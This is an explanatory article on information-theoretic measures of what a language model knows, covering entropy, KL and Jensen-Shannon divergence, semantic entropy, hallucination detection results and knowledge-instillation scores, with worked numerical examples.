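# Measuring what a language model knows: entropy and divergence compared

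## What a model's probabilities can say about what it knows

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it computes a probability for every word that could come next. A chatbot writes by drawing one of those words, adding it to the text and repeating. Researchers also use these probabilities to estimate how well the model knows a fact. Many of their measures come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and they fall into two families. Entropy measures how widely one set of probabilities spreads over the possible answers. Divergence measures how much that set differs from a second one. Low entropy and small divergence can both look like signs of knowledge, but the two measures can give conflicting results for the same answer.

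### How a prompt becomes a set of probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through the prompt "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of only four words. The network scores "all" at 1.2, "the" at 0.9, "your" at 0.1 and "that" at −0.5 as the next token. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The same method applies to questions. After "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" the token "Charles" should have a high probability, and once "Charles" has been added, so should "Darwin". The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it.

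The scores depend on the network's parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so if a model answers "Darwin" when nothing in the prompt supplied the name, the answer must have come from the weights. Researchers call facts held in the weights parametric knowledge. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with knowledge that a system retrieves from an outside source while answering. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites two estimates of how much a model's parameters can hold, about 2 and about 3.6 bits per parameter. By those estimates, a model with a billion parameters would hold between 250 and 450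 megabytes.

It is harder to tell whether a model contains a particular fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) regard the reliability of methods that search the network's internals as an open question, and define their terms by behaviour. A model *encodes* a fact if, given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, the model supplies the answer in more than half of its gradable responses on at least one of two tasks, continuing the passage or answering a question added at the end. It *knows* the fact only if it clears the same bar on each of four questions, two asking for the object of the fact and two, in reverse, for its subject. On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98%, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25–33%. Developers are especially likely to train on Wikipedia, so the share encoded may well be lower for more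 obscure material.

### Ranking the correct answer

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced an older, simpler test, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and had models rank about 21,000 words as candidates to fill it. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it predicts the missing word. The score is precision at k (P@k), which is 1 if the correct word is among the top k and 0 otherwise. The best model they tried, BERT-large, fills gaps using the words on both sides. On facts from the database Wikidata, it ranked the correct word first 32.3% of the time, averaged over 41 relations, and in the top ten around 60% of the time.

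Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence pattern per relation, and they treated their results as a lower bound on what the model knew because another wording might have drawn out more answers. Later work found that such tests can also overstate a model's knowledge. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, reports that BERT could guess some answers from superficial cues in the wording, and that its accuracy fell sharply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement. The scoring is also less suitable for facts with several correct answers. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) points out that "birds have ___" has many correct completions, so ranking against only one of them penalises a model for producing another.

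Even when there is only one correct answer, looking only at its rank discards most of the information in the probabilities. BERT-large completed "The original language of Mon oncle Benjamin is" with "French" at a probability of about 0.82. It completed "iPod Touch is produced by" with "Apple" at about 0.20, with "Nokia" next at 0.18. Both answers rank first, so both score a perfect 1. In *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Pezeshkpour (2023) gave this as one objection to rankings and proposed entropy and KL divergence instead.

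To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose two models answer a question about the capital of Australia, and only three answers are possible.

| Answer | Firm distribution, F | Loose distribution, L |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Sydney | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Canberra ranks first in both.

### The measures

All logarithms here are natural, so the unit is the nat. One nat is about 1.44 bits (McAllester, 2023, *Some Information Theory*).

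**Surprisal** is the negative logarithm of the probability of one outcome, S(x) = −log P(x). It is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. The surprisal of Canberra is −ln 0.90 = 0.105 under F and −ln 0.40 = 0.916 under L.

**Entropy** is the average surprisal over all outcomes, H(P) = −Σ P log P. For the firm distribution, H(F) = 0.90 × 0.105 + 0.10 × 2.996 = 0.394. The same formula gives H(L) = 1.089, just below the maximum for three answers, ln 3 = 1.099.

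Entropy depends on which outcomes one counts as different. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, warns that a model may divide its probability among "Paris", "PARIS" and other spellings of one answer. An even split between two spellings has an entropy of 0.693, even though both name the same city. An answer distribution can therefore run over tokens, whole strings or meanings, and semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. Entropy also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, the number by which the software divides the scores before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from about 1.2 to about 0.9 without changing any of the network's weights.

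**Cross-entropy**, H(P, Q) = −Σ P log Q, is the average surprisal under a second distribution Q when outcomes follow P. With outcomes from F and surprisals from L, it is 0.90 × 0.916 + 0.10 × 1.204 = 0.945.

**KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence**, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), is the part of the cross-entropy that comes from using the wrong distribution. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the identity H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q). Here KL(F‖L) = 0.945 − 0.394 = 0.551. Swapping the two distributions gives KL(L‖F) = 0.751, so anyone who reports a KL divergence has to give its direction. KL(P‖Q) is infinite whenever Q assigns zero probability to an outcome that is possible under P.

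**Jensen–Shannon divergence** avoids both difficulties by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2. The infomeasure software documentation page *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)* gives it as the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), or equivalently as the entropy of M minus the average entropy of P and Q. The divergence can never exceed ln 2. For F and L, the second form gives 0.890 − 0.742 = 0.148.

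**Mutual information** is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X). Suppose one model always answers Canberra, another always answers Sydney, and a coin toss decides which one replies. Before the toss, the entropy of the answer is ln 2 = 0.693. Once the result is known, the entropy is 0, so the mutual information is 0.693. If the coin chooses between F and L instead, the mutual information is 0.148, which equals their Jensen–Shannon divergence because the two calculations are the same.

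### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of error

A wide spread of answers can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because the question itself has several valid answers, and more knowledge would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is due to what the model does not know, and more knowledge would reduce it. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give the standard way to separate them. It averages the predictions of many versions of a model, each with parameters that the training data make plausible:

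entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the versions + mutual information between answer and parameters

The average entropy represents the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the mutual information represents the epistemic part. In the coin-toss case, where two versions of the model are each certain of a different city, all 0.693 nats are epistemic. If both versions gave the two cities even odds, all 0.693 nats would count as aleatoric. That classification is right only if the question has two answers, because versions that are ignorant in the same way produce the same figure.

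It is hard to tell from one distribution whether a model knows several correct answers or only what kind of word fits. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", BERT-large's five most likely answers were India, Uganda, Tanzania, China and Pakistan, at 3 to 5% each. All five are correct, but a model that had learned only that a country's name belongs in the blank might have produced much the same distribution.

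A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. If it gives a probability of 0.8 to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that miscalibration is small after the first stage of training, on large amounts of text; later stages, which turn the model into an assistant, can make calibration worse. A model can be calibrated without knowing the answers. For example, one that assigned 1/365 to every date for every person's birthday would be perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities would not help identify anyone's birthday.

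Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood produced by a model, while Kang and colleagues also include output that contradicts the prompt or a supplied document. Kalai's group asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Kalai's group also proves a lower bound on hallucination for arbitrary facts like this. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should be expected to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

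Researchers commonly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to show how well a measure picks out false answers. It equals the chance that the measure ranks a random false answer above a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. For example, if two false answers have entropies of 1.1 and 0.4 and two correct answers have entropies of 0.6 and 0.2, the false answer has the higher entropy in three of the four possible pairs of a false and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

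### Confidence, correctness and knowledge

None of these three guarantees the others. A model can be confident and wrong, as another of Kalai's tests shows. DeepSeek-V3 had to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1. Because the model gave only two different answers, the entropy of the sample is at most 0.693, compared with 1.099 for the three different birthdays, though neither set contains a correct answer. Researchers call this a confident error, meaning a false answer that the model repeats or gives high probability.

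A model can also be confident, and even right, without knowing the fact. *Mon oncle Benjamin* is a French title, so someone who had never heard of the film would say, fairly confidently, that its original language was French. BERT's probability of 0.82 is therefore weak evidence that its weights hold any information about the film.

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. The first answer is correct, but whether the model knows the capital depends on the definition of knowledge. The paper adapts five definitions from philosophy. Two of them rule out a lucky guess, one because a guess is not a belief and the other because nothing justifies it. *Inside-Out* (2025), by contrast, reports questions on which a model ranks the correct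 answer above every wrong candidate but fails to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Facts that a model knows perfectly but is extremely unlikely to generate made up 7.2% of the questions on average. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples almost certainly has a probability below 1%, so a measure that relies on sampled answers would record such a fact as missing.

### One distribution or two

Entropy is easy to compute because it uses only the model's own distribution, but this also limits what it can measure, however the formula is refined. If the labels in the firm distribution are swapped so that Sydney has 0.90 and Canberra 0.05, the entropy is still 0.394, because the sum depends only on the probabilities and not on which answer each belongs to. A divergence does change if the second distribution, called the reference distribution, gives Canberra a higher probability than Sydney. Researchers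 have used three kinds of reference.

The most direct comparison is between the model's distribution and the true one. When a question has one correct answer, the true distribution puts all its probability on that answer and has zero entropy. KL(truth‖model) is then the surprisal of the correct answer, which is 0.105 before the exchange of labels and 2.996 after it. Training reduces this surprisal. When several answers are valid, the true distribution has entropy above zero. The model's expected loss, which is the cross-entropy, is the sum of that entropy, which is aleatoric, and the KL divergence, which is epistemic. Kang and colleagues call these two parts Bayes risk and excess risk. They add that nobody can apply this split directly because the true distribution is unknown in practice.

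A second reference is the same model after the experimenter supplies the fact, in the prompt or through further training. Pezeshkpour uses this reference because supplying a fact the model already held should change its answer very little. The experimenter needs to have the fact, but not the full distribution of valid answers.

Other models can also serve as the reference, such as several independently trained networks. Mutual information or Jensen–Shannon divergence then measures how much they disagree, without requiring a correct answer. But if every network puts 0.90 on Sydney and 0.05 on each of the other cities, the divergence between them is zero.

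## Computing the entropy of a model's answers

The entropy of a model's answers to a question depends on whether one counts tokens, whole strings or meanings. To get an interpretable figure, an experimenter has to word the question, choose what to count, obtain probabilities or samples, compute the entropy, and compare it with the entropy a model without the fact would have.

### Wording the question

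The prompt should not give away the answer, because the aim is to measure what is stored in the model's weights. It should also specify the answer's length. Short answers vary less in phrasing, so they are easier to group, while full sentences are closer to how people use chatbots. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to process because each answer is one letter. But four options limit the entropy to at most ln 4 ≈ 1.386 nats, and the model may recognise a correct answer that it could not have produced without seeing the options.

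It's better to test a model with several wordings of a question than with one, because it can complete one sentence about the capital of Germany with Berlin and another with Hamburg. If it always does so, the answers to each wording have an entropy of zero, but the pooled answers have an entropy of 0.693, as in the coin-toss example. The difference is the mutual information between wording and answer, so it's worth recording both entropies.

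### Tokens, strings and meanings

The entropy of the next token takes the least computation. One run of the network gives the exact probability of every possible next token, which is enough for a question answered with yes, no or a letter. In a longer answer, the first token may be "The", and its entropy mostly reflects how the sentence might begin. Many researchers therefore average the entropy over all the tokens of an answer, but if the question asks for a city, this gives "the" as much weight as the city's name.

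String entropy treats each complete answer as one outcome. Nobody can list every possible string, so researchers usually estimate the entropy by sampling N answers and averaging their surprisals, −(1/N) Σ log P(s). Rare strings have large surprisals, so a few of them can change the average a lot. Length also affects the estimate. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a ten-token answer 0.35. Length normalisation divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives both answers the same score, log 0.9. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it because it has worked in practice, but acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification. It amounts to assuming that longer answers are no more uncertain than short ones.

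Both measures count differences in phrasing as uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy to avoid this. In the paper's example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the string entropy is still 0.94. But the two Paris answers have the same meaning, with a combined probability of 0.9, so the semantic entropy is 0.33.

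For most factual questions, entropy should be computed over the meanings of the answers. This takes more work because someone has to sample several answers and decide which ones mean the same thing.

### Probabilities and samples

An experimenter who has the model's weights can read the probability of every token. Some commercial interfaces return only the most likely tokens, which leaves the entropy uncertain. If the returned tokens hold 95% of the probability and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, the missing 5% could add as much as about 0.74 nats. That is more than the difference in entropy between the firm and loose distributions for Canberra (0.394 and 1.089 nats). Other interfaces return no probabilities, so the experimenter has to sample answers and count them.

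Even when probabilities are available, they may not come from the distribution that produced the samples. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), systems such as vLLM and the OpenAI interface typically report log-probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature the user chose for sampling. For example, Canberra has a probability of 0.40 in the loose distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the software would draw Canberra 47% of the time but could still report 0.40.

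#### Temperature

Temperature 1 is the natural setting for measuring the entropy of a model's answers, because the samples then follow the model's own probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the entropy, whether or not the model knows the answer. *HACK* (2025) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 increased the number of false answers that looked certain.

The best setting for detecting errors may be different. Kuhn and colleagues got their highest AUROC at 0.5, and explained it as a compromise: a higher temperature gives more varied answers, and a lower one gives more accurate answers. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, compared two fixed temperatures with one that they fitted on separate questions with known answers. For the model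 Qwen-2.5-7B, semantic entropy computed from counts gave these AUROCs:

| Questions | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions (searches) | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD (with the passage supplied) | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

In these tests the researchers graded an answer from the largest group of samples, so changing the temperature could also change the answer. When they instead graded the model's single most probable continuation, the TriviaQA scores hardly changed, at 0.755, 0.833 and 0.849, so the benefit comes mostly from the entropy. Fitting the temperature did not always help. On Natural Questions, two of the four versions of the measure did slightly better at 0.5.

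In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), by contrast, one detection score for semantic entropy rose from 0.548 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.699 at 1.0 and 0.773 at 1.4, with margins of about 0.04. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) warns that high temperatures add variation unrelated to the model's uncertainty, although its results at four temperatures between 0.3 and 1.0 show no steady trend. The best temperature probably depends on the model and the questions. Someone who only wants to describe the model's distribution can avoid the problem by using a temperature of 1.

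#### Number of samples

Small samples make entropy look too low. If an answer has a probability of 0.1, five samples miss it 59% of the time and ten miss it 35%. An entropy computed from counts also can't exceed ln N for N samples, which is 1.61 for five samples and 2.30 for ten. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) measured the effect on 175 coding problems with GPT-4o, grouping programs that behaved the same way. The average entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty, and grew much more slowly after that.

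Detection is less sensitive to the number of answers. Lamb and colleagues varied it from 5 to 25 and found little change in AUROC, while calibration improved up to about ten. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change if every question's entropy is too low by a similar amount. Ten samples are therefore a reasonable default for ranking questions, but two entropies are comparable only if they come from the same number of samples.

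### Semantic entropy step by step

Farquhar and colleagues first drew ten answers at temperature 1. Their software excluded the least likely tokens at each step, so these samples did not follow the model's distribution exactly. They then drew one more answer at temperature 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, and marked that answer as right or wrong.

The next step is to group the answers by meaning. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough, since "Canberra, which Walter Burley Griffin designed" entails "Canberra", but not the reverse. A second language model checks for entailment. Its input includes the question, so that "Paris" can count as equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris". The algorithm takes the answers one at a time and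 compares each with one member of every existing group. An answer that matches no group starts a new one. In the worst case, ten answers require 45 comparisons, each in two directions.

To check this step, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand. The groupings made by their model, DeBERTa, matched the labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. Some errors depend on what the question requires. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes gave "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The algorithm put these in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although the reference answer was 1998.

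Refusals need a separate rule because ten replies of "I don't know" all mean the same thing, so they have zero semantic entropy, just as ten correct answers do. When Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4, they assigned the maximum entropy if more than half of the answers contained a word or phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

What remains is to turn the groups into probabilities. Without token probabilities, the probability of a meaning is the fraction of samples in its group. Farquhar and colleagues call the result discrete semantic entropy. Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to the question about Australia's capital, and six mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. As strings, each answer has a frequency of 0.1:

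H(strings) = −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats

As meanings, the frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

H(meanings) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.90 nats

The missing 1.40 nats, most of the string entropy, come from differences in wording within each group: 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.3 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln 1. If all ten answers had meant Canberra, in the same ten wordings, the string entropy would still have been 2.30 nats.

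With token probabilities, the estimator adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in each group and divides by the total over all groups. The division is necessary because length-normalised probabilities don't sum to 1. For example, two answers that each score 0.9 would give their group a "probability" of 1.8. The entropy formula then applies as usual. Kuhn and colleagues had used a different estimator in 2023, the plain average of the groups' surprisals. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gives 1.34 instead of 0.90 because it weights rare and common meanings equally. Figures from the two papers are therefore not on the same scale.

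Token probabilities can distinguish answers that happened to appear equally often, but in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues the discrete version did about as well. It is also simpler and works with any interface that returns text.

All of these versions treat two meanings as either the same or completely different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object that "apple" is then as far from "granny smith" as it is from "house". They build a table of similarities between the answers and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues, which describe how much independent variation the table contains. For two equally weighted answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.693 when s is 0, 0.325 when s is 0.8 and zero when s is 1. Nikitin and colleagues prove that this measure can reproduce semantic entropy for any grouping, and in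 their experiments it was better at detecting errors. It is less suitable for short facts, because two neighbouring years, for example, are similar even though only one can be the year a person was born.

### The original detection results

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of models with up to 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the largest model's ten answers to a question contained an average of 1.89 meanings when its final answer was correct and 3.89 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 there, and counting the meanings gave 0.79. On CoQA, the figures were 0.77 and 0.66.

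Farquhar and colleagues made the method widely known with an experiment published in *Nature* in June 2024. They wanted to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw might produce a different answer. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets covering trivia, Wikipedia, biomedicine, Google searches and elementary arithmetic problems. For each dataset, they used 400 test questions and withheld any passage that contained the answer. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the reference answers.

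Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised string entropy. Farquhar and colleagues also tested P(True), which prompts the model with a set of its own answers and measures the probability it assigns to one of them being true. This method scored 0.698. A classifier they trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity scored 0.687. The AUROC for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

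String entropy was computed from the same models and the same number of answers, so the gain of about 0.1 is good evidence that grouping by meaning helps. The AUROC covers every kind of wrong answer, including errors that a model repeats consistently, which semantic entropy cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. The models date from 2023, so the figures are not estimates for current ones. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, so the ranking of the methods may have changed.

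For longer texts, the group had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. They split the biographies into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers added the original claim to each set of answers, computed the discrete semantic entropy and averaged it over the questions. If GPT-4 wrote Berlin in the biography but answered Hamburg all three times, the entropy would be zero without the claim and 0.562 with it. The method had a higher AUROC than P(True) or directly asking whether the claim was likely to be true. Its main weakness was that the generated questions sometimes missed the point of the claim.

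### Cheaper estimates

Ten extra answers to every question are expensive. Researchers have tried to avoid sampling altogether, and also to get more information from fewer samples.

#### Probes on hidden states

Each layer of a network computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether hidden states can be used to predict semantic entropy. For each training question, they saved a hidden state from one answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their discrete semantic entropy. They divided the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that made the entropies within each group as similar as possible. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of high entropy from a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers. Training requires sampling many answers,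 but it doesn't require knowing the correct ones. After training, the regression needs only one hidden state to make a prediction for a new question.

The probes distinguished high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer. They worked almost as well on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. When the researchers added passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no such passages.

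A probe can score well without any information about whether the model knows the answer. The biomedical dataset BioASQ has many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and so tend to have low entropy. Kossen and colleagues suspect that some very high scores on BioASQ came from detecting the type of question.

These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when the test questions came from familiar datasets, and better on unfamiliar ones, by roughly 2 to 11 AUROC points on average depending on the model and answer length. They did worse than methods that sample ten answers. A probe therefore suits a system that handles too many questions to sample several answers for each, while direct sampling is better for a careful study of particular facts.

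#### Bayesian estimation from few samples

If there are only two samples and they agree, the counting method gives an entropy of zero, which is overconfident because two samples could easily agree by chance. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) instead averages the entropy across a range of possible distributions over meanings. It describes this range with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of assigning probabilities to sets of probabilities.

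Suppose there are three possible meanings, and we start by assuming that every distribution over them is equally plausible. The expected entropy before any sampling is 0.833. It falls to 0.783 after two samples with the same meaning, and to 0.471 after ten. If the first two samples have different meanings instead, it rises to 0.883. Agreement lowers the estimate, but two matching samples don't bring it close to zero.

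The method improves on this in three ways:

- It uses sequence probabilities. If the model gives one string a probability of 0.95, the meaning of that string must have at least 0.95, so the entropy must be low. This makes the estimate useful even with a single sample.
- It does not assume that the number of possible meanings is known. It estimates which numbers are plausible from a separate set of questions, 200 per dataset in the experiments.
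- It keeps sampling until the uncertainty about the entropy falls below a chosen limit, so difficult questions get more samples than easy ones.

Ciosek and colleagues tested three models on four datasets. On average, their method needed 59% as many samples as the earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC. The advantage was greatest with very few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, their method scored 0.737 with two samples and 0.763 with five, while counting scored 0.670 and 0.734. With two samples from the newer Mistral Small model, semantic entropy did worse than P(True) on Natural Questions and worse than the plain log-probability of the answer on SQuAD. P(True) scored below 0.5 for Llama 2 on every dataset but between 0.65 and 0.84 for Mistral Small, which fits the earlier suggestion that it improves with more capable models.

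### Near-zero token entropy in small models

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) compared token entropy and semantic entropy in models small enough to run on a laptop, with 360 million to 1 billion parameters. The study tested seven pairs of a small and a larger model on five sets of questions, for a total of 35 settings. In 32 of them, the small model's mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both correct and incorrect answers.

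Token entropy and semantic entropy can differ widely on the same question. For example, Qwen 0.5B had to choose the best of four continuations of a passage, and the correct answer was B. It answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five samples at a temperature of 0.7 then gave D, A, B, D and C. Their semantic entropy is 1.92 bits (1.33 nats), the highest possible for five samples and four options.

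These two results can't both describe the same distribution. Mudgal reports that every token in such answers had a probability above 0.999. If that were true of the letter D, the chance of three or more of five samples being another letter would be at most about one in a hundred million, and a temperature below 1 would make it smaller still. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The two calculations may have used different prompts, settings or tokens. Until someone settles this, the example is weak evidence that token entropy fails in small models, but it shows why experimenters should check that reported probabilities match how often each answer was sampled.

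Mudgal also used semantic entropy to decide which questions to pass to a larger model. This was the most accurate of seven approaches in 13 of the 35 settings, and the largest gain was 50 percentage points. However, each setting had only 20 to 50 questions, and Mudgal did not test passing questions to the larger model at random, so some of the gain may reflect the larger model's ability. The method failed with Gemma3-1B because the model gave consistent but wrong answers.

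### What to compare the entropy with

The relevant baseline for a model's entropy is the entropy of the overall answer proportions in the dataset, rather than that of a uniform spread. Suppose that 80% of the films in a dataset are in English, 10% in French and 10% in Hindi. A model that had learned only these proportions could give the same three probabilities for every film. Its entropy would be 0.64 each time, below the maximum of 1.10 for three possible answers, even though it had no information about any particular film.

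In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. They then measured the loss, meaning the average surprisal of the correct attribute, on new wordings of the biographies. A model that ignores which person a biography describes must use one distribution Q for everyone. If the true proportions are P, its average loss is the cross-entropy H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q). The KL divergence is never negative, so this loss cannot be lower than H(P), the entropy of the proportions. The paper calls H(P) the "no knowledge" baseline, and any model with a lower loss must have learned something about individuals.

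The models in the experiment quickly learned the overall proportions and reached this baseline, then stayed there for a long time before they began to learn facts about individual people. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. During the plateau, a model could have fairly low entropy on any attribute with a few common values and still know nothing about any individual person.

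Experimenters can draw a firm conclusion from the baseline only by comparing it with the loss, which requires the correct answers. A model's entropy can fall below the baseline even when the model has no relevant knowledge. For example, a model that always answers "English" with certainty has an entropy of zero but knows nothing about any film. Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar effect in training, where models became overconfident about people who had never appeared in the data as soon as they started learning about individuals.

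An experimenter who lacks the correct answers can still test whether the model responds to the subject of the question. The experimenter asks about many films, averages the answer distributions, and subtracts the average entropy of the separate distributions from the entropy of the averaged one. The result is the mutual information between film and answer. It is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0 for the model that knows only proportions, and also zero for the one that always answers "English". A positive value shows that the answers depend on the film, though they may depend only on clues such as a French title. The prompt, temperature and number of samples must be the same throughout, or the difference will partly reflect the settings.

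Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, use "knowledge entropy" to mean how widely a model draws on its internal memory, rather than the entropy of its answers. They treat the network's feed-forward layers as a store of memory vectors, average how strongly 2,000 training texts activate each vector, and compute the entropy of those averages. In the OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, this entropy fell steadily during pretraining, and versions from later in pretraining were worse at learning new facts. Because the measure averages over many texts, it cannot show whether the model holds a given fact.

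## Measuring how far the answer changes when the model is told the fact

Pezeshkpour built two scores on the idea that reading a fact should hardly change a model's answer if the model already knew it. Both compare the model's probabilities before and after it receives the fact, so they also depend on whether the model uses what the experimenter tells it.

### Entropy change and KL divergence

Pezeshkpour calls supplying the fact "instillation". Let P be the model's distribution over the next word before instillation, and Q the distribution afterwards. The first score is the change in entropy, H(P) − H(Q). The second is the KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), with Q as the reference distribution. A score near zero means the model already knew the fact, and a larger score means it knew less.

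The paper prints the second score as −Σ P log(P/Q). The minus sign must be a mistake, because it would make every score zero or negative, and none of the paper's results is negative.

Suppose a model starts with the loose distribution from earlier (Canberra 0.40, Sydney 0.30, Melbourne 0.30) and moves to the firm one (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) after reading that Canberra is the capital. The entropy change is 1.089 − 0.394 = 0.695, and the KL divergence is 0.751. If the model had started with 0.90 on Sydney and 0.05 on each of the others, the entropy change would be zero and the KL divergence would be 2.457. Pezeshkpour added the KL score to detect changes like this one.

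Both scores can make a model look ignorant when it knows several correct answers. Suppose a model knows five countries that have diplomatic relations with Kenya, and gives each a probability of 0.20. After reading that India is one of them, it gives India 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each. The entropy change is 1.386 and the KL divergence is 2.083, although the model already knew about India.

### Supplying the fact by prompt or by training

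Explicit instillation puts the fact in the prompt. The model receives "Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama. Barack Obama is married to ..." instead of just "Barack Obama is married to ...". Implicit instillation fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on the same sentence with a gap for the name.

The explicit method takes little compute and works on models whose weights are not public, but the model can fill the gap by copying the answer from the prompt. If it copies with complete certainty, H(Q) is zero and the entropy change equals the original entropy, so the second measurement adds no information. Fine-tuning avoids this problem but needs a training run for each fact, and the result depends on the amount of training. Too little training leaves the distribution unchanged even if the model did not know the fact.

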